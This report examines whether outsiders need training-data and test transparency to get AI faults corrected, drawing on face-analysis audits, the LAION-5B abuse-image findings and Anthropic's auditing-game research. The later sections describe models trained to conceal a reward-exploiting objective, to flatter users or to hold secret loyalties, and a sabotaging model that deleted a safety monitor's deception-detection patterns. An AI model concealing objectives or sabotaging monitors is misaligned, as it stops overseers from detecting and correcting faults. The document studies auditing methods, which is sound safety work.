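# Transparency about training data and testing as a condition for correcting AI systems from outside

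## What outside correction is and what it needs to know

Transparency about training data and testing is the extent to which people outside an AI company can find out what its models learned from and how they performed in the company's tests. Developers of large models publish some of this information, but regulators, courts, researchers, customers and people harmed by a model often want more. They may want to protect privacy or copyright, compare products, or get a fault fixed. This report is about the last of these purposes, and how much outsiders must know about the data and the tests before they can make a developer correct a faulty AI system.

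Self-correction here means that a developer finds and fixes faults in its own AI system. It is enforced when someone outside the company can compel it, such as a regulator that can impose fines or a court that can order a change. A fault can be a harmful behaviour, a wrong in how the developer obtained its data, or a misleading test score. Machine-learning researchers use "self-correction" differently, to mean that a model revises its own answer, as when a chatbot rereads a calculation and fixes a slip. However well a model does this, it doesn't give anyone outside the company a say over the model's faults.

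### Harari's argument and a reply

In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that institutions stay sound when they have mechanisms for finding and admitting their own mistakes. Science is a leading example, because universities and journals reward researchers who overturn accepted results. The US Constitution also has such a mechanism, a procedure for its own amendment, whereas nobody is entitled to change a scripture that believers take to be the word of God. In the interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari told Nathan Gardels that democracies correct themselves through elections, which let voters reverse a mistake made at the centre of power. Elections do this reliably only while courts and the press remain independent of the people in office.

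Correction mechanisms "need to understand the things they are supposed to correct", Harari writes in a passage copied into one reader's notes, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*. Citizens, legislators and judges cannot supervise a bureaucracy if they cannot follow how it reaches its decisions, and Harari expects AI to make this problem worse. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, let judges use risk scores from an opaque algorithm provided that a written warning about possible bias came with them. Harari regards the warning as empty because the court did not tell judges how to act on it. He proposes institutions in which experts, aided by computers, vet algorithms and explain the results to everyone else, so that not every citizen has to understand every algorithm.

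In *Review of Yuval Noah Harari's "Nexus"*, the technical writer Tom Johnson (2025) says software companies already have a mechanism of this kind, since they release new versions often, listen to users and change course. In his example, users complained that OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost its predecessor's warmth, and the company restored it in version 5.1. Johnson also doubts that models are as opaque as Harari supposes, because developers manage to improve them from one version to the next.

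The GPT-5 episode does show a correction that required no disclosure, but it was an easy case. Any user could see the change in an ordinary conversation, the people who minded were customers, and OpenAI was still free to ignore them. If a model instead rejected qualified job applicants from one group more often than from another, each applicant would see only a single decision, so the pattern might produce no complaints. Developers' ability to improve their models is evidence of what developers know, which may be much more than outsiders do.

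Harari's argument also has a gap, because it concerns understanding in general and does not show that anyone outside a company needs the training data or the test records. The model's answers may sometimes be enough, depending on how faults get into a model and what the outsider is trying to do about them.

### How developers train and test a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. In pre-training, the long first stage, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model, much of it from the web, and a program gradually adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. In fine-tuning, the smaller stages that follow, the developer adjusts the weights further to shape the model's behaviour, using example answers, people's ratings of the model's answers, or tasks whose results a program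 can check. "Training data" covers everything the model learns from at any stage, including licensed works, human ratings and text that other models wrote. The data's provenance is the record of where it came from, who or what produced it, and on what terms.

Similar faults can have different causes. If a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief, the cause may be web text that repeats the mistake or human raters who gave higher marks to agreeable answers. Removing the web pages would help in the first case but do little in the second.

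An evaluation is any test of what a model can do or how it behaves, before or after release. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. If a benchmark's questions or answers are in the training data, the model's score will be too high, much as a student's would be after seeing a leaked exam paper. This problem is called contamination, and because of it an outsider often cannot interpret a test result without knowing something about the training data.

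Outsiders who run their own tests usually have black-box access, meaning they can send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input. Neither kind of access includes the training data, and a company can publish its weights while keeping the data secret.

### The five steps of correction

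Correction from outside involves five steps: noticing a fault, tracing its cause, ordering a remedy, carrying it out, and checking that it worked. A hypothetical medical chatbot that recommends doses too high for small children can illustrate what an outsider would need to know at each step.

Noticing the fault takes the least information. A pharmacist with black-box access could find it by asking about children's doses, without knowing what was in the training data. Test records would still help. If they showed that the developer had tested the chatbot only on adult cases, the pharmacist would know where to look. If the developer advertised a high score on a benchmark of paediatric questions, outsiders would need to know whether those questions were in the training data, because training on them could raise the score and hide the fault.

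Tracing the cause is harder. The doses might come from an outdated reference book in the pre-training data, from a shortage of text about children, or from raters without medical training who preferred confident answers. Someone who sees only the outputs can guess which explanation is right and perhaps support the guess by asking the model carefully chosen questions. Confirming it would probably require seeing the data, or at least being able to search it. Results from tests that the developer ran between stages of training would also help, because they could show whether the fault was present before fine-tuning.

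The more specific a remedy is, the more an authority must know to order it. A regulator could require the developer to bring the error rate on children's doses below some threshold by any method. For that, the regulator needs a trustworthy test but no knowledge of the training data. To order the developer to delete the outdated book and retrain the model, the regulator must know that the book is in the training data.

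The developer then carries out the remedy, and outsiders need records of what it did. It may have retrained the model or only filtered its answers. It may also have tried unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of the data. These remedies can look the same when someone asks ordinary questions, but they may differ in how well they work on unusual ones.

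If the pharmacist checks by asking the original questions again, the chatbot may pass only because the developer trained it on those questions, and it may still fail in slightly different cases. The person checking therefore needs either questions the developer has not seen or reliable information about what went into the new training data. If the developer was ordered to delete something, good answers are weak evidence that it complied, and only the data or a record of it can confirm that it did.

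### Levels of data transparency

"Knowing the data" could mean reading a paragraph on a company's website or having a copy of every file. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides this range into levels according to what the developer discloses.

Level 1 is documentation. Level 1a describes the contents of the data: its size, its types of source, whether it includes personal information, copyrighted works or text from other models, and how the developer cleaned and filtered it. Level 1b describes the supply chain, including who collected the data, under what consent or licence, which vendors took part, and how the data's labellers were paid or credited.

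Level 2 is access to the data itself. With membership access (2a), an outsider submits a document, such as a web page or a book, and learns whether it was in the training data. The answer can be unclear, because short or common passages appear in many places and someone has to decide how close a match must be. Subset access (2b) provides part of the data, such as a sample or the prompts the developer used to generate synthetic text. Full access (2c) provides all the data for one or more parts of training, validation and testing.

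Shen and colleagues then ask which level each purpose of transparency requires. Three of their purposes illustrate the spread.

| Purpose | Minimum disclosure | Difficulty in verifying it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing products that do not use personal data | 1a: a statement about personal information | Individual users lack the tools to test the statement comprehensively |
| Finding out whether test questions were in the training data | 2a: membership access | Confirming the answers requires the data itself, though benchmark results may offer hints |
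| Making sure that the data is representative | 2b or 2c: a subset or the full data | It is hard to show that the developer left nothing out |

Current laws mostly require no more than level 1. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can serve many different tasks) to publish a summary of their training data, and California's AB 2013 requires high-level descriptions of datasets. Shen and colleagues found no policy that mandates membership access. They use the term "specification gap" for the difference between the stated goals of transparency and the disclosures needed to reach them. For example, a developer could comply fully with these laws and still leave a person unable to learn whether their data had been used.

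The right level of disclosure would not be enough either, because someone has to check that the disclosures are true. Food labelling in the United States is a discouraging precedent. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet Shen and colleagues report that the agency and its counterpart at the Department of Agriculture both stopped using random sampling to verify labels. Even accurate disclosures may not change what companies do. If every model that writes news well depends on copyrighted articles, for example, customers who object cannot switch to a comparable model trained without them.

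A more basic difficulty is that training data does not fully determine how a model behaves. Developers can correct for a skewed dataset during training by giving more weight to scarce examples. Shen and colleagues therefore hold that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. Even someone who had read all of the chatbot's training data would have to test the chatbot on children's doses. Access to data is most useful for explaining a fault or proving where material came from, but it cannot replace evaluation.

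### What developers disclose without being forced to

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on voluntary disclosure. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. The index has 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company might disclose about how it builds a model, the model itself, or the model's use and effects. Twenty indicators concern data, including a group that covers the five main sources for each way of acquiring it. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13, using the companies' own reports for seven and gathering the information themselves for the other six.

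The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Training data was among the most opaque areas, along with training compute and the use and impact of models after release. Companies disclosed more about test results, but often left out the details others would need to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its evaluations, so outsiders could not reliably rule out contamination from published information.

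Changes in the Index explain part of the fall in the average. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team revised the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. It also added four companies, all of which scored below the average. But these changes probably don't explain all of the fall. Only 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Some disclosures also stopped. Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs, one of the better performers, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

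The differences between companies may be more instructive than the average. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. They may score higher because corporate buyers ask for this information and can take their money elsewhere, which members of the public rarely can. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

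The December 2025 edition is still the latest on the Index's website. More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, at least for data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable models released as "open" and found that none came with the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. Full disclosure is therefore possible, though a public body has fewer trade secrets to protect than a company with competitors.

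### A strong claim and a weak one

The view that correction depends on transparency can take a strong or a weak form. In the strong form, outsiders who know nothing about the training data and tests cannot get a fault fixed. In the weak form, outsiders can get fewer faults fixed when there is less transparency.

One clear counterexample would disprove the strong claim. Johnson's account of GPT-5 comes close, although OpenAI acted voluntarily. The weak claim is more plausible but harder to test, since no one can count the faults that went unnoticed. Evidence for it has to come from comparisons in which people look for the same fault with different amounts of information, or from cases where we can name the missing fact that stopped a correction.

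Neither claim specifies who needs the information. A court, a regulator or an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement may see data that the public never will. If their access is enough to get a fault fixed, correction requires that the right people have access, and publication matters mainly where no such people exist or where they fail to act.

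## Two faults that outsiders got fixed: face analysis and the LAION-5B image set

A 2018 audit of face-analysis software is probably the best candidate for a counterexample to the strong claim. The auditors saw only the products' outputs, and the companies improved the products within months. In 2023, by contrast, researchers could search the LAION-5B training data itself, and they found links to images of child sexual abuse in it. Developers have long since replaced the products and models involved, but both cases can be followed from the discovery of the fault to a check of the remedy, which is rare.

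### An audit that used only outputs

Some face-analysis software classifies gender, labeling the face in a photograph male or female. In 2017 several companies sold this as an online service. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, used the same black-box access as any customer to test the services of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. The companies' documentation did not mention the training data and gave no results on existing benchmarks.

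The existing benchmarks would have been little help anyway. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the people in two of them by skin type and found that 79.6% in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. Only 4.4% of the people in the first were darker-skinned women, so a product could have misclassified all of them and still scored above 95%.

The auditors therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and their members have a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist placed each face on a standard six-point scale of skin types, and the auditors counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. The test was easy because people in official portraits mostly face the camera in good light.

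Overall, the products were right about 87.9% to 93.7% of the time, which might have satisfied a buyer, but their error rates varied much more across the four groups.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

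Photo quality could have explained some of this, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and included many people with lighter skin and many with darker skin. The pattern remained, and all of Microsoft's errors on those portraits were on darker-skinned women.

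### What the companies did next

In December 2017, about two months before the findings became public, the auditors sent the three companies a copy of the paper that did not name them, though the published version did. IBM released a new version of its product after 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after 189 and 190 days. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

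| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Raji and Buolamwini think that naming several competitors at once helped, since each company had reason to worry that the others would fix the problem first. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Nobody had run the test on their products in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. We know only that in 2018 they performed roughly as well as the audited companies had a year earlier. IBM and Microsoft provide better evidence, since both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The largest improvements also came in the group that the audit had singled out, although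 the products already made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men.

I think this is enough to reject the strong claim.

The fault shrank even though no company disclosed any training data, because the auditors had a repeatable test and had kept the test set from the companies. Nobody enforced the correction. The companies were responding to publicity and competition, which do not always lead to a fix. When the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, audited Amazon's face recognition, Amazon defended the technology.

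### What the auditors could not find out

Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the training data had too few faces like the ones the products got wrong, but they could not check. The companies' announcements implied that more varied data had solved the problem, but outsiders still did not know what the new data contained or how much of the improvement came from changes in the training method.

A remedy that nobody can inspect may introduce a new fault. To address the weaknesses that the audit had exposed, IBM built a face-recognition dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs on Flickr. The people who uploaded the photographs could not have known about this use, let alone agreed to it. Measuring error rates would never reveal the lack of consent, and a company that gathered faces without asking might even get a better score.

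It was also unclear whether the improvement held beyond the test. The auditors had published enough detail for a company to rebuild the test set from government websites and tune its product to it. IBM tested its software on a replica and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. The rates differed because IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. A customer who saw only IBM's figure would have thought the fault was nearly fixed. The missing information in this case was about the company's testing, not its data.

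Other uses of face analysis had similar problems. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms, many of them on verification (deciding whether two photographs show the same person). False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. A buyer could not assume that a company which had fixed one product had fixed the rest, though the NIST results do not show that the gender-classification fix had failed.

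### A search of open training data

LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, published it in 2022, partly so that outsiders could audit a dataset of that size. The list contains no pictures, so developers must download them from the links to train a model. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators, used parts of it.

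For some time nobody audited LAION-5B for child sexual abuse images, the check that mattered most. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that LAION's leaders knew as early as 2021 that they might be collecting links to such images. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, attributed the delay to the law, which does not allow ordinary people to look for these images, although users of the dataset had traded anecdotes about them. Thiel began work in September 2023, after someone outside Stanford had raised the problem and failed to get anyone to act.

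Child-protection organisations keep databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), mainly by using software to look for matches to these fingerprints. Other software picked out likely abuse images that were not yet in the databases. The researchers did not view the images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view them, checked the results where it could.

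Thiel found 3,226 suspected abuse images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. About 30% of the links he checked no longer worked, though a developer who had downloaded the images earlier might still have them. Thiel guessed that the dataset had contained two to five times as many such images as he found.

### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, a day before Stanford published the report. No court had ordered the withdrawal, but LAION had much less choice than the face-analysis companies because the images were illegal to possess. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) added in its withdrawal notice that European data protection law required such material to be deleted immediately.

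Cleaning the dataset was harder than withdrawing it, because anyone with an old copy could compare it with the new one. If LAION had removed only the illegal links, that comparison would have produced a list of links to abuse images. Re-LAION-5B, released in August 2024, therefore leaves out 2,236 links that matched fingerprints from Thiel and two child-protection organisations, along with about 65 million other entries that LAION's filters had marked as suspicious, which makes the illegal links hard to pick out (LAION, 2024). Owners of old copies can still clean them by deleting every entry that was removed, without looking at any of the images. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million entries, including most sexually explicit images.

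LAION regards 2,236 as an upper limit on the links to abuse images, because many of the links were probably dead, and says this figure refutes much higher estimates. But the limit covers only images that the partner organisations knew about by July 2024, and nobody can say how many unknown ones remain.

### The models already trained on the old version

None of this changed the models already trained on LAION-5B. Removing data from a trained model is harder than removing it from a list. The main concern was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older version with few safeguards, from which users had probably made thousands of other models. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said that nobody could take it back because many people had copies on their own computers (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*).

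Runway, which had developed version 1.5, left it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face until late August 2024, eight months after LAION withdrew the data. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked Runway a few days before the removal why the model was still available. Runway said it had planned to retire models it no longer maintained.

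A model trained on the cleaned list might still be able to produce abuse images, because a generator trained on ordinary photographs of children and adult pornography may combine the two. Thiel thought the abuse images probably had some influence on the models, but could not say how much. Deleting links dealt with one fault, the illegal images in the dataset. The second fault, the models' ability to make new ones, called for broader changes, such as keeping explicit images and images of children out of the same training set.

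### The two cases compared step by step

The face auditors did not need the training data to notice the fault, and the data would not have shown how often each product failed. Outputs alone were not enough to reveal the fault in LAION-5B. Child-safety researchers already knew that image generators could produce abuse images, but had assumed that the models were only combining innocent photographs with adult pornography. The outputs were consistent with that explanation, and only a search of the data showed that it also contained real abuse images. This supports the weak claim, since outsiders with less access would have missed the fault.

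Access to the data was of limited help in tracing the cause. Thiel could prove where the illegal images were, but not how much they contributed to the models' behavior. The face auditors had only a plausible guess about the cause, but that was enough because they demanded a lower error rate and the companies could choose how to achieve it. Thiel mainly asked LAION to remove particular material, which nobody could have requested without knowing it was there.

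The two groups also gave different amounts of warning. LAION complained that it learned of the findings from a journalist the day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It said the late notice delayed its response. The face-analysis companies had two months' notice. Early notice gives a developer time to prepare a fix, but it also leaves the public uninformed for longer.

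LAION's fix was much easier to inspect, because outsiders can compare the old and new lists, whereas the face-analysis companies revealed little about what they had changed. The results of the companies' changes were easier to check. Raji and Buolamwini could measure directly whether the products had improved, but outsiders can learn little from a cleaner list about how models trained on it behave, and nothing about models trained on the old one.

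### Face analysis and open datasets since then

In June 2020, during protests against racism in the United States, IBM said it was leaving the face-recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its own until Congress passed a law on the subject. These steps went well beyond the improvements of 2018, but the companies were also under far more political pressure than an audit could produce.

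Public testing has not removed the underlying problem. NIST still publishes comparisons of face-verification algorithms, and *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between demographic groups persist in the latest results. In Britain, police inspectors found in November 2026 that the algorithm police use to search stored images for suspects was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The inspectors also found mistakes that a better algorithm would not correct. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some users had uploaded blurred photographs.

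In *Saving Face*, Raji, Buolamwini and colleagues (2020) warn that audits of this kind can harm the people they are meant to protect, especially since face data is so sensitive.

LAION has since released large open datasets of video and audio, but many commercial developers now disclose less about their training data than they used to. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* (2023) describes how Google released everything needed to reproduce a model's training data in 2019 but only a single sentence about the data for a model in 2023, and how OpenAI came to withhold all information about pre-training. Thiel said that some newer versions of Stable Diffusion were safer but came with less information about their training.

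This gives developers a reason to keep their training data secret. LAION's openness exposed it to a scandal that a company with equally bad but secret data could have avoided. Thiel suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. OpenAI told reporters in 2023 that it did not use LAION's data, but outsiders could not run Stanford's search on the data it did use.

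## An audit experiment: finding a hidden objective with and without the training data

A direct test of the weak claim would give several groups the same faulty model but different amounts of information about it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has come close to running such a test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe how they deliberately trained a fault into a model, taught it to conceal the fault, and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could search the training data succeeded, and the one that could only send messages to the model failed. But the teams also differed in other ways, and some later auditors have succeeded without the data.

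### How the model acquired its objective

Developers often fine-tune a chatbot using people's ratings of its answers. Since people cannot rate every answer the chatbot produces in training, the developer first trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. The reward model then scores the chatbot's answers, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model has a bias, such as scoring long answers too highly, the chatbot may learn behaviours that raise its score without helping anyone.

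Marks and colleagues wanted their model to have a more general fault than a single bad habit. They intended it to do whatever it had learned would score highly with reward models, including things users would not want. They call this an objective because the model behaves this way across many situations, including ones not seen in training. The objective is hidden because the model generally does not disclose it when asked.

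Marks and colleagues began by inventing 52 biases for reward models. For example, the fictional reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is out of place, and lower scores to answers that advise users to see a doctor. The researchers then had a Claude model write about 520,000 documents set in a world where researchers at Oxford had discovered all 52 biases. Some of the documents looked like paper abstracts or company memos, and one was a food blogger's post about chocolate. The team continued the pre-training of a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on these documents. Afterwards it could answer questions about the biases, but it acted on them barely more often than before.

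Fine-tuning changed that in two stages. The model first learned from example answers that exploited 47 of the biases. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This stage rewarded answers that exploited the 47 biases and penalised any mention of them, and a quarter of its prompts tried to get the model to confess. The model discussed the biases in 39% of its replies to such attempts before this stage and in about 3% afterwards.

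### Checking that the objective was general

The model might simply have memorised 47 separate habits. To test this, Marks and colleagues kept the other five biases out of the fine-tuning by removing every example answer in which one of them could have applied. The original Claude 3.5 Haiku showed these five behaviours in 17% of the answers where they were possible. The invented documents raised the rate only to 20%, but by the end of fine-tuning it was 45%, although nobody had rewarded the model for any of them.

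A second check used biases that none of the documents mentioned. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models oddly favored blocks of code, and then asked about a different article. The fine-tuned model tended to include an unnecessary block of code in its answer. It did this less when the article attributed the preference to someone else, such as mathematicians, so it had not just become more suggestible.

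Marks and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning on a model that had never seen the documents, and the behaviours were much rarer. The documents therefore contributed to the fault, even though they contained only claims about reward models and no instructions to exploit them. Someone searching the fine-tuning data for examples of the five held-out behaviours would have found none.

### The rules of the game

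The teams knew almost nothing about how the model had been trained. They had about a day to look for anything worrying. The organisers then planned to give them one behaviour to explain over about two more days, or one more day for the fourth team. When asked for a poem, the model added rhymes about the poem itself. This was the behaviour the teams would have to explain, and one of five that nobody had rewarded. Each team had to identify the cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. A report counted as correct only if it said that the model was exploiting biases it had learned about, and named more than 90% of them.

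Teams 1, 2 and 3 received the model's weights and three datasets. The largest was a sample of 4.5 million pre-training passages, of which about one in 10,000 came from the invented documents. The others were about 70,000 example conversations from fine-tuning and about 10,000 high-scoring conversations from reinforcement learning. The organisers left out the attempts to extract confessions, which would have revealed the hidden objective. Team 4 had only black-box access and no data.

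Teams 1 and 2 could also use sparse autoencoders, a tool that splits a model's activations into many "features". Each feature tends to be active on a certain kind of text, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the training passages that activate it most. The organisers asked Team 3 not to use this tool.

| Team | Access | Hours until the discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
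| 1 | Weights and data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Black-box access only | Not found after more than 14 | More than 70 |

In each case, the team discovered that the model had learned about a set of reward-model biases. The team could then get the full list by searching the data or asking the model.

### How three teams found the documents

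One researcher solved the problem for Team 1. He gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features that became active. After almost 200 features, he reached one whose top training passages came from the invented documents about biased reward models.

Team 2 needed more steps. It chatted with the model, listed its odd behaviours, and found a feature that was active whenever an answer showed one of them, for example by ending with a film recommendation. Similar features led the team to a few fine-tuning examples in which the organisers had accidentally left traces of the model's private planning notes. The team used the same format to draw out more odd behaviours and put a list of them into a prompt. The eighth most active feature on that prompt led the team to the documents.

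Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's answers, in which the model appeared to be making private notes about what it should not mention, and let the model continue. Among hundreds of continuations, they noticed references to reward models and to an Oxford study. They were about to search the data for these terms when a search for a fictional person's name found the relevant documents. The name recurred because the model that wrote the documents kept reusing a few names. Marks and colleagues think the planned search would have succeeded immediately, so this luck probably made little difference.

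Team 4 came close to finding the hidden objective when it noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but it never connected this to reward models. It found fewer than 15% of the behaviours and no correct explanation for them. The team struggled partly because it could not rule out a much simpler theory, that the developer had directly trained the model to do each odd thing. Seeing the fine-tuning data would have given the team evidence against this theory, because the data contained no examples of some of the behaviours.

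The task was still possible without the data, because the model describes the Oxford study and can list all 52 biases when asked directly about the study. But Team 4 did not know there was a study to ask about.

A regulator acting on Team 4's report could have ordered the developer to remove the listed behaviours. The developer might have complied fully and still left most of the fault in place.

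### How much of the gap was due to the data

Team 4 lacked both the weights and the data, but Team 3's success suggests that the missing data was why Team 4 failed. Team 3 had the weights but only sent the model inputs and read the outputs, so the data was the only access it used that Team 4 lacked. Marks and colleagues later showed that the data could almost have been enough by itself. They entered the sentence that Team 1 had given the model into a simple search program that ranks passages by similarity of meaning. The program, which did not use the audited model, ranked one of the invented documents 20th out of millions.

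Differences between the teams' members are harder to discount. Teams 1 to 3 were Anthropic researchers, who may have been more familiar with how Claude models are trained, while Team 4 had five researchers from outside the company. Anthropic staff had also built and tuned the tools for Teams 1 and 2 before the game. Only one team was in Team 4's position, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its access from the effect of its experience. Team 4 did spend enough hours to rule out a lack of effort.

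Access did not guarantee success, and chance also played a part. Before the game, an Anthropic researcher tested an early version with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 and had found nothing after nine hours. The organisers had planned Teams 1 and 2 as one team, but split it after one member in New York found the documents before most of his colleagues in California were awake. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the company's summary of the work, calls access to the data crucial in this game but advises against drawing strong conclusions from the performance of four teams.

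The biggest problem with generalising from the game is how the fault was made. The documents described the cause in plain words, and the sample often placed several of them next to each other. A real fault may come from thousands of texts that each contribute a little and never mention it. Marks and colleagues doubt that keyword searches would help much with real pre-training data. The organisers also knew what the teams needed to find and made sure the sample contained it. A developer that gave outsiders a sample of its real data, which Shen and colleagues call subset access, might accidentally leave out the texts that reveal a fault.

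### Audits that worked from behaviour

Later experiments suggest that auditors can often notice a fault without the data, even if they cannot explain it. In the largest, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or holding a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model with 13 sets of tools, none of which searched the training data.

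The agent succeeded about 37% of the time by conversation alone, and more than 50% of the time with the best tools, which used another model to write a wide variety of prompts for it. These figures are somewhat generous, since the agent could submit up to ten guesses and needed only one to be right. They also vary widely between faults. The agent easily found flattery, which appeared in nearly every answer, but often missed behaviours that depended on the context, such as being unusually positive only when talking to Anthropic's researchers.

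Behaviours that the researchers had planted using documents describing them were also much easier to find than those planted using example conversations. Marks and colleagues used documents for the central part of their model's fault, so it may have been one of the easier kinds of model to audit, with or without the data.

Three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company's work were even easier to identify. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, mixed them with two harmless models and ran all five through Anthropic's automated testing system, which produced about 2,100 transcripts of their behaviour. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits correctly classified all five within two hours. In one transcript, a model assigned to repair a safety monitor had deleted the patterns the monitor used to detect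 deception.

The automated system alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the right transcripts, but lost the evidence by averaging over thousands of transcripts. Here, having a person read the existing test records made more difference than any new access would have. The models had not been trained in concealment, so the perfect score is little evidence that an auditor would find faults like the one in the 2025 game. The auditor also only had to identify the saboteurs, not explain what had made them so.

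When a model conceals its objective, conversation can be nearly useless for finding it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, December 2025) repeated the reward-model experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public. Marks and colleagues had found that their model revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of cases when it continued a text about the assistant instead of chatting. For the new model, the rate was close to zero with this method and with the other conversational methods the researchers tried.

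Sheshadri and colleagues did find a feature inside the model that was active both when it exploited a bias and when it processed the invented documents. In the original Llama model, the same feature was mostly active on text about chemistry and other technical subjects, with some text about AI. An auditor without the documents might not have been able to interpret it. They did not ask any teams to audit the model, so the replication has no success rate to compare with the original three out of four.

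Even a partial description of the data may help an auditor who cannot see it. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* reports on games in which auditors had to identify which of two nearly identical models had a hidden harmful behaviour. For language models, the effective methods needed hints about the kind of data that had caused the behaviour.

### The same game with AI auditors

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh many times, so researchers can measure what each kind of access contributes. In 2025 Anthropic gave the original model to an agent that could chat with it, inspect its features and search its training data. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. It tended to stick to an early theory. When the researchers ran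 many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

This was much worse than the human teams had done with similar access, even though Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent. A second agent, which only held conversations, found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in other models. It did so by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read.

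Neither result isolates the effect of the training data. A later experiment isolated it using a natural language autoencoder, a tool made of two language models. One turns an activation from the audited model into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training both to make the reconstruction accurate tends to make the descriptions more informative, although they still contain invented details.

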